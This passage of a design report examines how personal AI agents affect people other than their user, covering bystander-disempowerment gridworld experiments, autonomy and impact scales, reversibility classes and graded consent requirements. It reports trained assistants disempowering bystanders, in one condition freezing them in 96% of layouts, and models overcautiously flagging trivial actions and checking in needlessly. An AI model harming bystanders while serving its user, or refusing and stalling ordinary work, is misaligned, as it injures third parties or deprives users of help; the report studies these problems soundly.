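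Six of the eight models scored above 90% when asked whether the data belonged to more than one person. But seven scored below 74% when asked to identify the other people whose information was involved, and five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing would be appropriate.

The 90% scores are less impressive than they look. The correct answer to the ownership question was always yes, so a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%. Sharing was also inappropriate in every case, so the test could not catch a model that objects to everything. The question about identifying the other people is more informative, because a model cannot answer it with a fixed yes or no.

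The models also came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which date from 2024, and current models may do considerably better. But Hussain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers to privacy questions did not reliably predict how they acted when carrying out a task. The scenarios also described the shared material in a few sentences, whereas Nora's agent would have to notice Lena in years of email. A designer would be unwise to rely on the model alone to find affected people.

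### Measuring lost options

Someone else who wanted the campsite loses an option, and neither a privacy rule nor a count of messages would detect that loss. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, propose a way to measure such losses, which they call bystander disempowerment. A bystander is someone who acts in the same surroundings as the user but whom the assistant is not trying to help. In one of their examples, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work.

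Their measure starts from effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A person's empowerment is high if his different actions lead to different results, because you can then infer a lot about what happened from what he did, and it is zero if the result is the same whatever he does.

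In an illustrative example, an office has one meeting room with four afternoon slots. Nora's colleague Samir needs the room for one slot a day, which is equally likely to be any of the four. He asks only for that slot, and if it is taken, he gets no room. Nora's agent books first and always holds the same slots.

| Slots the agent holds | Samir's chance of getting his slot | Samir's empowerment |
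|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 2.00 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50 bits |
| 3 | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 0% | 0 bits |

Samir's request fully determines the result, so his empowerment equals the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows his request. When the agent holds three slots, Samir gets the one free slot with probability ¼ and no room with probability ¾. The uncertainty is ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3), or 0.81 bits.

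Suppose Nora needs one slot a day, but her agent holds three so that she can choose later. Samir loses 2.00 − 0.81 = 1.19 bits a day, or about 5.9 bits over a five-day week, compared with what he would have if the agent booked only the slot she needs.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. When the agent takes its first slot, Samir's chance of getting the room falls from 100% to 75%, but his empowerment does not change because "no room" counts as one more distinct result. Empowerment measures his influence over what happens, regardless of whether he likes it. A designer should therefore check both columns.

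Empowerment does reflect whether Samir can predict the free slot, while his chance of success does not. Suppose the agent still holds three slots but picks them at random each day. Samir's chance remains 25%, but his empowerment falls to 0.5 bits because he can no longer learn which slot will be free and schedule his meetings then.

### The definition and the theorem

Yang and colleagues add up a person's empowerment at each step of an episode, giving later steps slightly less weight. They then define the assistant's effect by comparison:

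bystander disempowerment = bystander's total empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's total empowerment with the actual assistant

A positive result means the actual assistant has disempowered the bystander, but the result depends on the reference. If the reference were an assistant that held all four slots, Nora's agent would count as having increased Samir's empowerment by 0.81 bits a day.

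Their theorem concerns actions that, relative to the reference, increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does. The result must be positive, meaning the assistant has disempowered the bystander overall, if that excess multiplied by the smallest loss any such action causes the bystander is larger than everything the bystander could gain from the rest of the assistant's behaviour.

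In a simplified version of the meeting-room case, Samir loses at least 1.1 bits on each of five days when Nora's agent makes extra bookings, or at least 5.5 bits in all. If the agent also releases some bookings early, and this gives him back at most 2 bits, he is worse off by at least 3.5 bits. The theorem amounts to little more than the fact that losses greater than gains leave a net loss, and it can't be used to predict how often this will happen. It is useful in practice because it directs attention to how often the agent makes such trades, since an agent that could take every room but rarely does will do little harm.

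### The gridworld experiments

Yang and colleagues built gridworlds, simple simulations in which characters move between squares, to see how often disempowerment occurs. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. Boxes and walls get in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained the assistant by trial and error, with rewards that depended only on the user.

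The study compared two objectives, one that rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment and one that rewarded it for helping the user reach an inferred goal. It gave the assistant four sets of abilities and used 100 generated layouts for each set. The baseline was an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

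| What the assistant can do | Objective: user's empowerment | Objective: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander or to avoid harming them in any of these conditions. The objective made a clear difference only when the assistant was powerful. The gap between the columns is small enough to be chance in the first two rows, but in the last row the same layouts produced rates of 27% and 96%.

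The researchers suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for those movements and had less to gain from stopping them.

Giving the assistant more power sometimes lowered the rate. Under the empowerment objective, it fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only those beside it. The researchers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user has to get in the bystander's way less often, but they did not test this separately.

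The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In a different set of 110 layouts, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and they offer no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person.

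### How far the results carry over

The percentages do not carry over to personal agents. The program that generated the layouts placed the user where boxes could trap them, put boxes there, and kept the remaining boxes away from the bystander's path. Every layout was a five-by-five grid, so the three characters were seldom far apart. Results also varied with the choice of layouts. The same empowerment objective disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of the main layouts but in 96% of the 110 layouts used for the joint objective.

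Using a random assistant as the reference causes another problem. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need that corner. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander had lost nothing. For a personal agent, a better reference would usually be what the user would have done without it. Nora would probably have booked one slot by hand, because holding three and cancelling two is tedious.

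The experiments also measured something narrower than the definition. For each possible first move, the software simulated a total of three steps, with all other moves random, including the assistant's, and recorded where the person ended up. This measures how restricted someone's movement is at a given moment, but leaves out how the trained assistant would respond during those steps.

Real bystanders also adapt. The simulated bystander kept taking the shortest route to its goal, but Samir could complain to Nora or book earlier. If he gets his own agent, the two agents may compete for the room, and colleagues without agents would lose the most. Yang and colleagues leave adaptation to future work, so their results don't show whether it would reduce or increase the losses.

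Finally, a personal agent built on a language model isn't normally trained to maximise one user's control over an office. It has learned something about manners from human text, so it might not take every slot. But a user can produce the same behaviour with one instruction, such as "always keep an afternoon slot free for me". The experiments show that an assistant can take options from other people without any hostile aim, and that the goal it is given can matter as much as its abilities. They don't show how often this will happen in offices or on booking sites.

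### What recorded incidents add

Unlike simulations, incident reports can show who has been harmed so far. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers classified each incident by who was harmed, what the harm was and what led to it. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not directly or intentionally used the system. Damage to reputation was the only type of harm that mainly affected those who had.

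This result supports looking beyond the user, but the sampled incidents differ greatly from a personal agent's everyday work. The researchers recorded malicious use in 198 of the incidents, about 40%, and many of these involved deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people). Someone who makes a deepfake to defraud a company intends the harm, so asking that user for approval would not prevent it.

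Li and colleagues warn that the databases are probably not representative. Journalists and the public notice a celebrity deepfake, but employees hide their unauthorised use of AI and companies have little reason to publish internal failures. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that accumulates slowly, and they would almost certainly never include Samir's lost meeting rooms.

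The classification may also have skewed the result. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group harmed. Harm to a whole community was therefore more likely to stay in the data than harm to one user. When a report was unclear about whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case.

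An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite. It covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI, and note that a separate study of speech generators agrees with their finding. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while Li's team did it by hand, which may explain part of the difference.

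The incidents most similar to a personal agent's errands are probably those in which nobody intended harm. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after poor AI-generated stories overwhelmed their editors. Each sender may have wanted only to get a story published, but the editors lost time and other writers lost a place to send their work. A designer who considered only one submission would have seen a single recipient and no harm.

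### Questions to ask about an action

A designer can put these questions to any proposed action, such as "reserve three weekends at the campsite":

- Who will receive something from the agent, and what will they have to do about it?
- Whose information will the agent read, and what might it work out or reveal about them?
- Could a microphone or camera pick up anyone who doesn't know it is on?
- Who else uses this assistant, account or calendar, and what will they see or find changed?
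- What does the action use up, and who would otherwise have had it?
- What would happen if the agent did this every day, or if a thousand other agents did the same?
- Which of these people would find out, and would it be early enough for them to object?

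## Placing actions by autonomy and by effect on other people

These questions give a designer a list of people for each action. To set a permission, the designer also needs to know how much Nora takes part in the action. She may have asked the agent to hold three campsite weekends, or the agent may have held them overnight on its own initiative. Either way, the family that logs on at breakfast loses the same places. Researchers have published several scales of autonomy and several of impact, but similar words mean different things on different scales, so a designer has to check what each one measures before using it.

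### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts on a suggestion only if the user approves it |
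| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's plan and output directly, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works alone for long stretches, but asks for preferences and direction | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless something blocks it or it reaches a consequential action | Lists in advance which actions need approval, supplies logins, and accepts or rejects proposals |
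| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

In the paper's example, one agent works at all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. At each level, the user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code while the user does the research. At level 5, it produces the whole report. The middle levels are harder to tell apart. When the report needs a format, the agent asks a user in the consultant role what she wants, but it gives a user in the approver role a bulleted summary and waits for a yes or no. Agents at the lower levels also stop for logins and consequential actions, so a consultant can veto these just as an approver can.

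The example illustrates Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. A better model therefore does not by itself justify dropping an approval step from Nora's design. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background.

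Autonomy is harder to separate from capability at level 4, where the agent has to know when to ask. A developer can program a stop at every login page, but an agent that stops before "consequential" actions must be able to recognise them, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. Their proposed test of autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it completes enough tasks. If it doesn't, the evaluator gets more involved in each round until it succeeds. The rating alone would not show whether an agent failed the first round because its developer made it wait for approval or because it wasn't good enough.

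The levels describe a relationship between an agent and its user. The paper discusses other people mainly at level 5, which it presents as easier to justify in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

### Profiles of whole agents

Some researchers define autonomy as an ability, not a design choice. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, call it an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes judging it from an agent's code. Its scale covers the agent's possible actions, its environment, how multiple agents interact, whether they consult the user and whether the system keeps logs. An agent with unrestricted internet access counts as more autonomous than one in a protected container, so the scale combines autonomy with reach.

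Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep more properties apart. They rate an agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (its ability to perceive and change its environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). They rated four systems, all of them now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
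|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go. The authors consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system is reliably aligned, its capabilities are limited, and its effects are completely contained.

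Efficacy is the dimension closest to measuring an agent's effect on other people, but it doesn't capture who those people are. It combines the agent's degree of control with its type of environment, which can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. An agent that can only switch on Nora's bedroom lamp acts on the physical world and would rate 3. One that can only email a club of 200 members acts through its readers and would probably rate 2. An agent that only observes always rates 0, although it might work out from Nora's mailbox that Lena is pregnant. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as initial guidance and suggest that adding dimensions such as scale of impact and reversibility could improve it.

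### Rating the action instead

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies the consequences of actions in phone apps. The team, mostly from Apple, drafted a taxonomy, and 12 experts revised it in four workshops, adding a category for effects on other people.

The final version has 35 specific categories under ten headings:

- the user's intent
- the impact on the interface
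- the impact on the user
- the impact on other users
- reversibility
- what remains after a reversal
- what happens if the action is repeated
- whether the effect depends on outside circumstances
- whether anyone can verify that the action worked
- whether the impact is immediate, lasting or delayed

The heading "Impact on other users" covers sharing content with them, exposing their data to third parties and changing how they see the user. The last of these mainly harms the user, in this case Nora. "Other users" also implies people who use the same system or a related one, so the heading would cover Lena's phone number but probably not the family that wanted the campsite.

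Fifteen participants then recorded 250 sequences of actions that they thought an agent shouldn't carry out by itself. Annotators judged 209 of these complete enough to rate. They called an action minimal if they would let an agent do it unasked, moderate if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and significant if they would insist on doing it themselves. About 27% were minimal, 49% moderate and 24% significant. This "impact" rating therefore measures how much autonomy annotators would give an agent as its users. An annotator who didn't mind an agent holding campsite reservations for three weekends would call that minimal, regardless of the effect on other campers.

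The researchers also tested five language models. A version of GPT-4 that could read screenshots did best on the overall rating, matching the annotators 58% of the time when given the taxonomy, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. A model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 49%. Some errors were overcautious. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. An agent that made many such mistakes would interrupt its user unnecessarily.

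Results for impact on other users look much better, with 11 of the 14 reported scores between 79% and 87%. But a model that always answered "no impact" might have scored nearly as well, because about 85% of the test sequences came from two older collections that consist mostly of browsing and searching, which rarely affect anyone else. The paper doesn't report that baseline. Accuracy on reversibility ranged from 47% to 67%. People also found reversibility hard to judge, since the first two annotators agreed in only 55.5% of cases.

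These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Nobody seems to have published a retest with current models, which would probably score higher. Better models would still not settle cases where the annotators disagree.

### Why a single score misleads

With one scale for autonomy and another for impact, it is tempting to multiply them. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do this for AI agents in banks. They score impact (I) from 1 to 10 and autonomy (A) from 1 to 5, and add a score for the agent's tools (T), which they cap at 20:

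risk = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go into Tier 1, which has the strictest tests, and agents below 15.2 go into Tier 3. The cap on tools keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many of them. One simulated agent has 60 tools but can only read documents. Adding up its tools would have given it 32 points, enough for Tier 1, but the capped formula gives it 9.2.

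The formula does worse with approvals. The simulated trading agent has an impact of 10, autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, for a total of 35.2. If the bank requires a person to approve every trade, autonomy falls to 1, the score drops to 11.2, and the agent moves from Tier 1 to Tier 3. Every agent with an autonomy of 1 belongs in Tier 3, because its score can't exceed 14 however much damage it could do. Tier 1 agents must pass tests with adversarial prompt injections, while Tier 3 agents need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. The bank could therefore skip the injection tests and rely on reviewers to spot bad trades, even though reviewers miss some errors.

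The scoring also counts approval twice, because approval is part of how impact is defined. Narayanan and Nagaraj define an impact of 10 as direct write access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation, and an impact of 5 as recommendations to a human decision-maker. The approval step might therefore halve the impact score as well, which would bring the total down to 8.2.

Multiplication makes sense for real quantities, such as the number of actions, the probabilities and the dollars in the formula for Nora's expected loss. For example, $100 is twice $50. Levels only give an order, so autonomy 4 is higher than autonomy 2 but not necessarily twice as high.

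AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sorts agents into four scopes from "no agency" to "full agency". In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) objects that a single scale cannot separate an agent that only reads data but runs unsupervised from one that can change data but needs approval each time. He also thinks "no agency" is the wrong name for read-only agents, because they choose what to look up and can reveal private information by inference. Both objections are sound. He proposes a grid with three kinds of data access (read-only, write-only, and both) and three levels of independence.

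Huang then numbers each axis from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two numbers. The unsupervised read-only agent scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that reads and writes under close approval scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the score loses the distinction the grid was meant to preserve. A write-only agent with medium independence scores 2 × 2 = 4 and ranks above both, but this ranking depends on the numbers chosen. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 would keep their order, but the other two agents would score 5 and the write-only agent would rank below them.

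The score also conflicts with his own judgement. He calls a fraud detector that reads payments without supervision "inherently lower risk" than a write-only agent that needs human approval, yet he scores the fraud detector 3 and the write-only agent 2.

Even "approval" can be at opposite ends of these scales. At level 1 of the bank scale, a person approves every action, while at level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user approves only the consequential ones. Nora sees one draft and one button, so she couldn't tell which design she was using. A designer therefore can't transfer a level number from one scale to another.

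A bank with hundreds of agents may still need one ranking to decide what to test first. It can rank the combinations of impact and autonomy by judgement and write down its reasons so that other people can dispute them.

### A grid for actions

No published framework appears to plot an agent's autonomy against its effect on several other people. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) limits an agent's autonomy by the "blast radius" of the actions it can combine, but this radius is a security distance between actions, not a measure of how many people they affect.

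The grid below is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested whether two designers would fill it in the same way. Its columns apply the five user roles to a single action. For a message to Paul, Nora is an operator if she writes it with the agent's suggestions, and a collaborator if she edits the agent's draft and sends it. She is a consultant if she answers questions about the evening and the tone and the agent does the rest. She is an approver if she approves or rejects the finished text, and an observer if she finds the sent message in the log. The rows describe the affected people's position just before the agent acts.

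| Who is affected | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user only | | | | Delete Nora's old tax records | Sort her downloaded files |
| People who expect the dealing and can answer | | Draft a reply to Paul | Haggle with a buyer after asking Nora for her lowest price | Invite Paul to dinner | Confirm Thursday with Paul under "allow always" |
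| Identifiable people who do not know of it | | Summarise the family thread for a cousin, including the brother's lost job | | Send Lena's number to Paul | Work out from old emails what Lena can eat |
| Many people, or people nobody can identify | Correct the spelling in Nora's public review | | | Message the whole club | Hold three campsite weekends |

If an action affects several people, it belongs in the lowest row that applies to any of them. Paul asked for Lena's number and expects an answer, but Lena doesn't know about the request, so sending the number belongs in the third row. An unexpected message to a stranger falls between the second and third rows. The third is safer because the stranger can't object until the message has arrived.

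An action's column depends on what happens each time the agent takes it. If Nora taps "allow always" on an invitation, later invitations move from the approver column to the observer column, even if their wording is identical.

Changing only the recipient can move an action through all four rows. Suppose the agent writes "Lena can't come on Thursday because she's at the clinic", and Nora approves each use of it. Saving it as a private note affects only Nora, who already knew. Sending it to Lena to check the date reaches someone who expects to hear from Nora and can correct it. Sending it to Paul reveals Lena's appointment without her knowledge. Sending it to the club's mailing list reveals it to 200 people, and Lena may find out only when she reads the message herself. The last three actions use the same words, tool, access token and tap on the screen, so a rule about sending email can't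 treat them differently unless it includes the recipient's address.

The grid only describes a design. Whether the agent should be allowed to do what is in a particular cell is a separate decision.

### Severity and reversibility need their own checks

Two actions in the same cell can have very different consequences. Committing Sebastian Heyneman to a 24,000-franc sponsorship belongs in the same cell as confirming dinner with Paul, because the agent was negotiating with a businessman who expected the exchange and could reply. The rows aren't ordered by severity either. Deleting Nora's tax records affects only her and could cost her thousands of dollars, while a New Year greeting to the whole club takes up a few seconds of each member's time.

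In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rate reversibility separately from severity, because even a reversible action can do serious harm before someone undoes it. They sort calls to software tools into five classes. R0 covers calls that only read. R1 covers calls after which the earlier state can be restored exactly, and R2 covers those where restoring it leaves a limited difference that the user accepts. R3 is the default for destructive operations within a closed system. R4 includes calls that deliberately send content to outsiders and any call the classifier doesn't recognise.

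Exact restoration is possible only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A personal agent's actions often don't meet the last condition. For example, Nora can delete the invitation from her sent folder, but Paul has already read it.

Undoing an action can also harm someone else. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased changes that another writer had made in the meantime. Similarly, if Nora's agent restored a shared calendar to Monday's version, it would delete whatever her partner had entered on Tuesday.

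The reversibility classes can't replace the rows of the grid because they don't measure how much an action affects other people. Sending Paul "Thursday works" and publishing Nora's medical records are both R4. A change that triggers a notification keeps the class of the change, so moving a calendar entry could count as fully reversible even if the calendar service emails every guest.

The ratings are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed the draft classes of 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools and were higher for 67. The review was not independent, but its results, like the disagreement among the phone-app annotators, suggest that a designer should ask a second person about reversibility.

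*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action on a single scale that combines reversibility and consequence. External communication is seventh and "hard to reverse", while bounded transactions, such as blocking a card, are eighth but "partially reversible". This order may be right if the transactions have larger consequences, but someone who sees only the rank can't tell which property produced it. The seventh class also includes both notifying one customer and publishing to everyone.

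Reversibility can also change over time. Experts in workshops run by Zhang and colleagues at Apple pointed out that some apps let users retract a message for only two minutes, and that an order is easier to cancel before it ships. A designer should therefore note who can undo an action and until when. The entries below are illustrative judgements for five actions from the grid.

| Action | A plausible bad result | Who can undo it, and until when |
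|---|---|---|
| Sort downloaded files | Nora spends an hour looking for a document | Nora, at any time, if the agent kept a list of its changes |
| Delete old tax records | Nora can't answer a question from the tax office | Nora, until the storage service empties the bin |
| Confirm Thursday with Paul | Paul pays for a babysitter he didn't need | Nobody completely, though Nora can reimburse him |
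| Send Lena's number to Paul | Lena gets calls she doesn't want | Nobody, unless Lena changes her number |
| Hold three campsite weekends | A family loses its holiday | Nora, until the family makes other plans |

### Why the grid holds actions and not agents

In one evening, Nora's agent might sort her files unasked, consult her about a buyer's offer and wait for her to approve an invitation. No single autonomy level describes all three actions. If the designer sets the agent's level by its most dangerous action, Nora will have to approve the file sorting too. Averaging the levels of all its actions would hide the dangerous one. Feng and colleagues' framework allows for this difference at level 4, where the user lists the actions that need approval.

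Ratings of whole agents have other uses. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate could help developers decide how to test the agent or whether to connect their own agents to it. But it would cover only one combination of model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. Muse can write its own connections to new services, so its certificate might go out of date during a single task.

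An action also has to be described specifically enough to be placed. "Send email" covers everything from a note to Paul to an announcement to the whole club, so the designer needs to place "send this text to this address". Waghmare and Sufi's software can make such distinctions because its rules check the details of a tool call as well as the tool's name.

But placing actions one at a time can miss what they do in combination, as with the emails that together suggested Lena's pregnancy. Waghmare and Sufi's software addresses part of this problem. Once an agent has read data in a session, the software assigns R4 to any later call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. A designer can also place a whole sequence in the grid, in addition to its separate steps. Reading Lena's emails and then writing to Paul belongs in the third row, even if the message mentions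 only a restaurant.

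## Deciding whose permission an action needs

Sending Lena's number to Paul affects Lena without her knowledge, but that alone doesn't show whether Nora's approval is enough. For some actions, a designer may want to add a permission layer, which is a condition the action must meet even when the user has granted the agent general access. The layer can be a question to another person, a notice, a delay or a fixed limit.

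### Why the user's approval may not be enough

The argument for such layers has four premises:

1. A user can accept risks to herself, but she can't waive claims that belong to other people.
2. She gets the benefit of an action, while other people bear part of the cost.
3. She often doesn't know what those people would object to.
4. An agent acts at a volume and speed that remove ordinary social restraint.

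A claim here means something that Nora would wrong a person by ignoring. If Lena told Nora about an illness in confidence, Lena has a claim to Nora's silence, and only Lena can release her from it. Nora can't release herself by tapping "approve", just as she can't forgive a debt that somebody owes to Paul. Nora has more say over risks to herself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says users have a right to make decisions about their own lives. It also says consent affects how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm, and gives the example of a user who wants information that could harm only that user.

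Products don't always separate the two kinds of risk. When OpenAI launched an earlier agent, it told users "you're always in control". Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* found that OpenAI ultimately left the trade-offs to the user, who decides what information to give the agent. The group also asks what happens to the data of the user's family or employer. Nora can make the trade-off for her own tax records, but not for her brother's account of losing his job.

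An action can affect someone without breaching a claim they hold. The family that wanted the campsite had an interest in it but no right to it, so Nora doesn't wrong them by booking a weekend she intends to use. If holding three weekends is wrong, it must be for another reason, such as taking more than a fair share.

Economists call a burden on people outside a transaction a negative externality, and Kolt argues that an agent aligned only with its user's goals leaves such burdens out. In a hypothetical example, Nora's agent asks 40 club members whether anyone can lend her a tent. Borrowing one would save her 30 minutes, but each member spends a minute on the message, so together they lose 40. Writing to all 40 herself, at a minute each, would have taken Nora ten minutes more than the tent saved, so she would probably have asked only three friends who camp. The effort of writing would have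 protected the other 37 members, although nobody designed it to. Mailing lists removed some of that effort long ago, but an agent can also choose the recipients and write each of them a personal message that is harder to ignore.

Other people don't always lose, of course. Paul may enjoy the dinner more than Nora does.

Nora may know her friends well enough to judge what they would mind and still miss a leak of their secrets. Many participants in the chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues missed leaks of their own secrets, and they would probably do worse with a friend's. The agent may not catch these leaks either, because it can read about Lena's illness without knowing whom she has told.

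Agency law gives some support to the premise about volume and speed. Kolt cites the long-standing point that delegation increases risks to the public, partly because the principal can do more and partly because an agent may do things the principal wouldn't. People who act for others also risk their reputations, but Kolt doubts that such informal sanctions would deter an AI agent. Nora might hesitate before typing the news of Lena's illness to Paul, but if she has given the agent standing permission, it can send the news without anyone hesitating first.

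Agents weaken and delay social restraint rather than remove it. Language models learn some manners from human text, and Nora still has to face Lena afterwards, but the embarrassment comes after the messages have gone out.

With that correction, the argument shows that Nora's approval isn't always enough, and that her judgement protects other people less when an agent acts for her than when she acts herself. It doesn't show that everyone affected must consent.

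### The objection from everyday life

An agent that needed consent from everyone it affected could do almost nothing for Nora. People contact, mention and compete with one another every day without asking. Nora doesn't need Paul's permission to invite him to dinner, or Lena's to tell someone that they had lunch together, and she doesn't consult other drivers before she takes a parking space.

Such a rule would also be impossible to follow. The agent can't ask Paul whether it may contact him without contacting him. To ask the family that wanted the campsite, it would first have to collect information about strangers to find out who they were. Kolt considers it highly impractical, if not impossible, to get informed and specific consent from all the principals of a popular AI agent. Getting consent from third parties would be harder still, because many have no account with the provider and don't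 know that the agent exists.

The requests would be a burden. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60 of the agent's 200 weekly actions affect two other people each, so it has to send 120 requests a week. If everyone had such an agent, people would also receive an average of 120 requests a week and, at 20 seconds each, spend 40 minutes answering them. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests can shift work onto the people involved. They add that recording who requested, contributed or approved what means keeping more information about those people.

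Requiring everyone's consent would also give some people a veto they shouldn't have. A tenant doesn't need her landlord's agreement to complain about him, even though he would object and has a good deal to lose. Likewise, if a woman asks her agent to find a lawyer because her husband is violent, the agent must not ask the husband first.

The objection defeats a universal consent rule, but it is weaker against narrower consent requirements, because some are already part of everyday manners. Most people ask before they pass on a friend's number or accept an invitation on her behalf, and these customs developed among people with limited time. When an agent invites Paul to dinner, it does what Nora would have done, so the same customs apply. Custom offers less guidance when the agent messages 40 people at once or infers a pregnancy from three separate clues, since hardly anyone did these things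 before agents. Even then, the remedy doesn't have to be consent. Letting the agent hold a campsite for only one weekend at a time, for example, protects other campers without anyone having to contact them.

Permission layers will still delay some harmless actions, and designers will sometimes guess wrongly about what people mind. Anthropic considers excessive caution a real drawback. It tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and it lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

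### Five graded requirements

The scale below keeps agreement for the cases that need it. It is an untested proposal, not a published standard.

| Requirement | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No extra step | The people affected would expect this from the user herself, at this volume, and lose little if it goes wrong | Ask Paul whether Thursday suits him |
| Notice | Someone might act differently if he knew that an agent was involved | Haggle with a buyer over Nora's bicycle |
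| A chance to object | The action changes something a person relies on, but she can stop it in time and silence does her little harm | Move a household appointment in the calendar Nora shares with her partner |
| Prior agreement | The action uses something that only another person can give, such as a confidence, a phone number or a commitment | Send Lena's number to Paul |
| Refusal | The action would wrong someone or do severe harm, and no agreement the agent could obtain would change that | Write to Lena's clinic in Lena's name to get her test results |

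A designer can start with refusal, work up the table and stop at the first criterion that fits the action. If an action affects several people, the strictest requirement for any of them applies. The people affected may also disagree about what the agent should do, which is a separate problem.

"No extra step" means no step beyond the approval that Nora's own settings require. Whether a message needs an extra step depends on how many the agent sends as well as what they say. Paul expects an invitation from her, and perhaps one reminder, but not a new proposal every morning until he accepts.

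A notice gives a person information he can use. A buyer who knows that he is haggling with software may choose his words more carefully or ask to deal with Nora. The notice has to reach him before he commits, and the agent's software should send it. Chen and colleagues describe guidance for wearable AI devices that may rely on wearers to alert people nearby or stop recording in sensitive places, and cite research questioning how reliably people do this in everyday use. A notice also protects only the person who receives it, so telling Paul that software wrote a message about Lena's illness does not protect Lena.

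To give someone a chance to object, the agent describes the change, says when it will happen and waits. Nora's partner might have until eight in the evening to reject the new time for the plumber. If he says nothing, the agent goes ahead. He may not have seen the message, so this requirement suits only changes that he can reverse or that inconvenience him little. There is little evidence on how well it works. The review by Chen and colleagues mentions a right for participants to veto an AI system's proposals only as a suggestion for future work.

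Prior agreement means that the right person has actually said yes to a particular purpose. If Lena agrees that Paul may have her number to arrange a lift, the agent shouldn't treat this as permission to give it to the whole club. Instead of contacting Lena itself, the agent can tell Nora that it needs Lena's agreement and let Nora ask, so that Lena doesn't get a message from a machine. The agent then has to take Nora's word for the answer, so the layer protects Lena if Nora is careless, but not if Nora lies.

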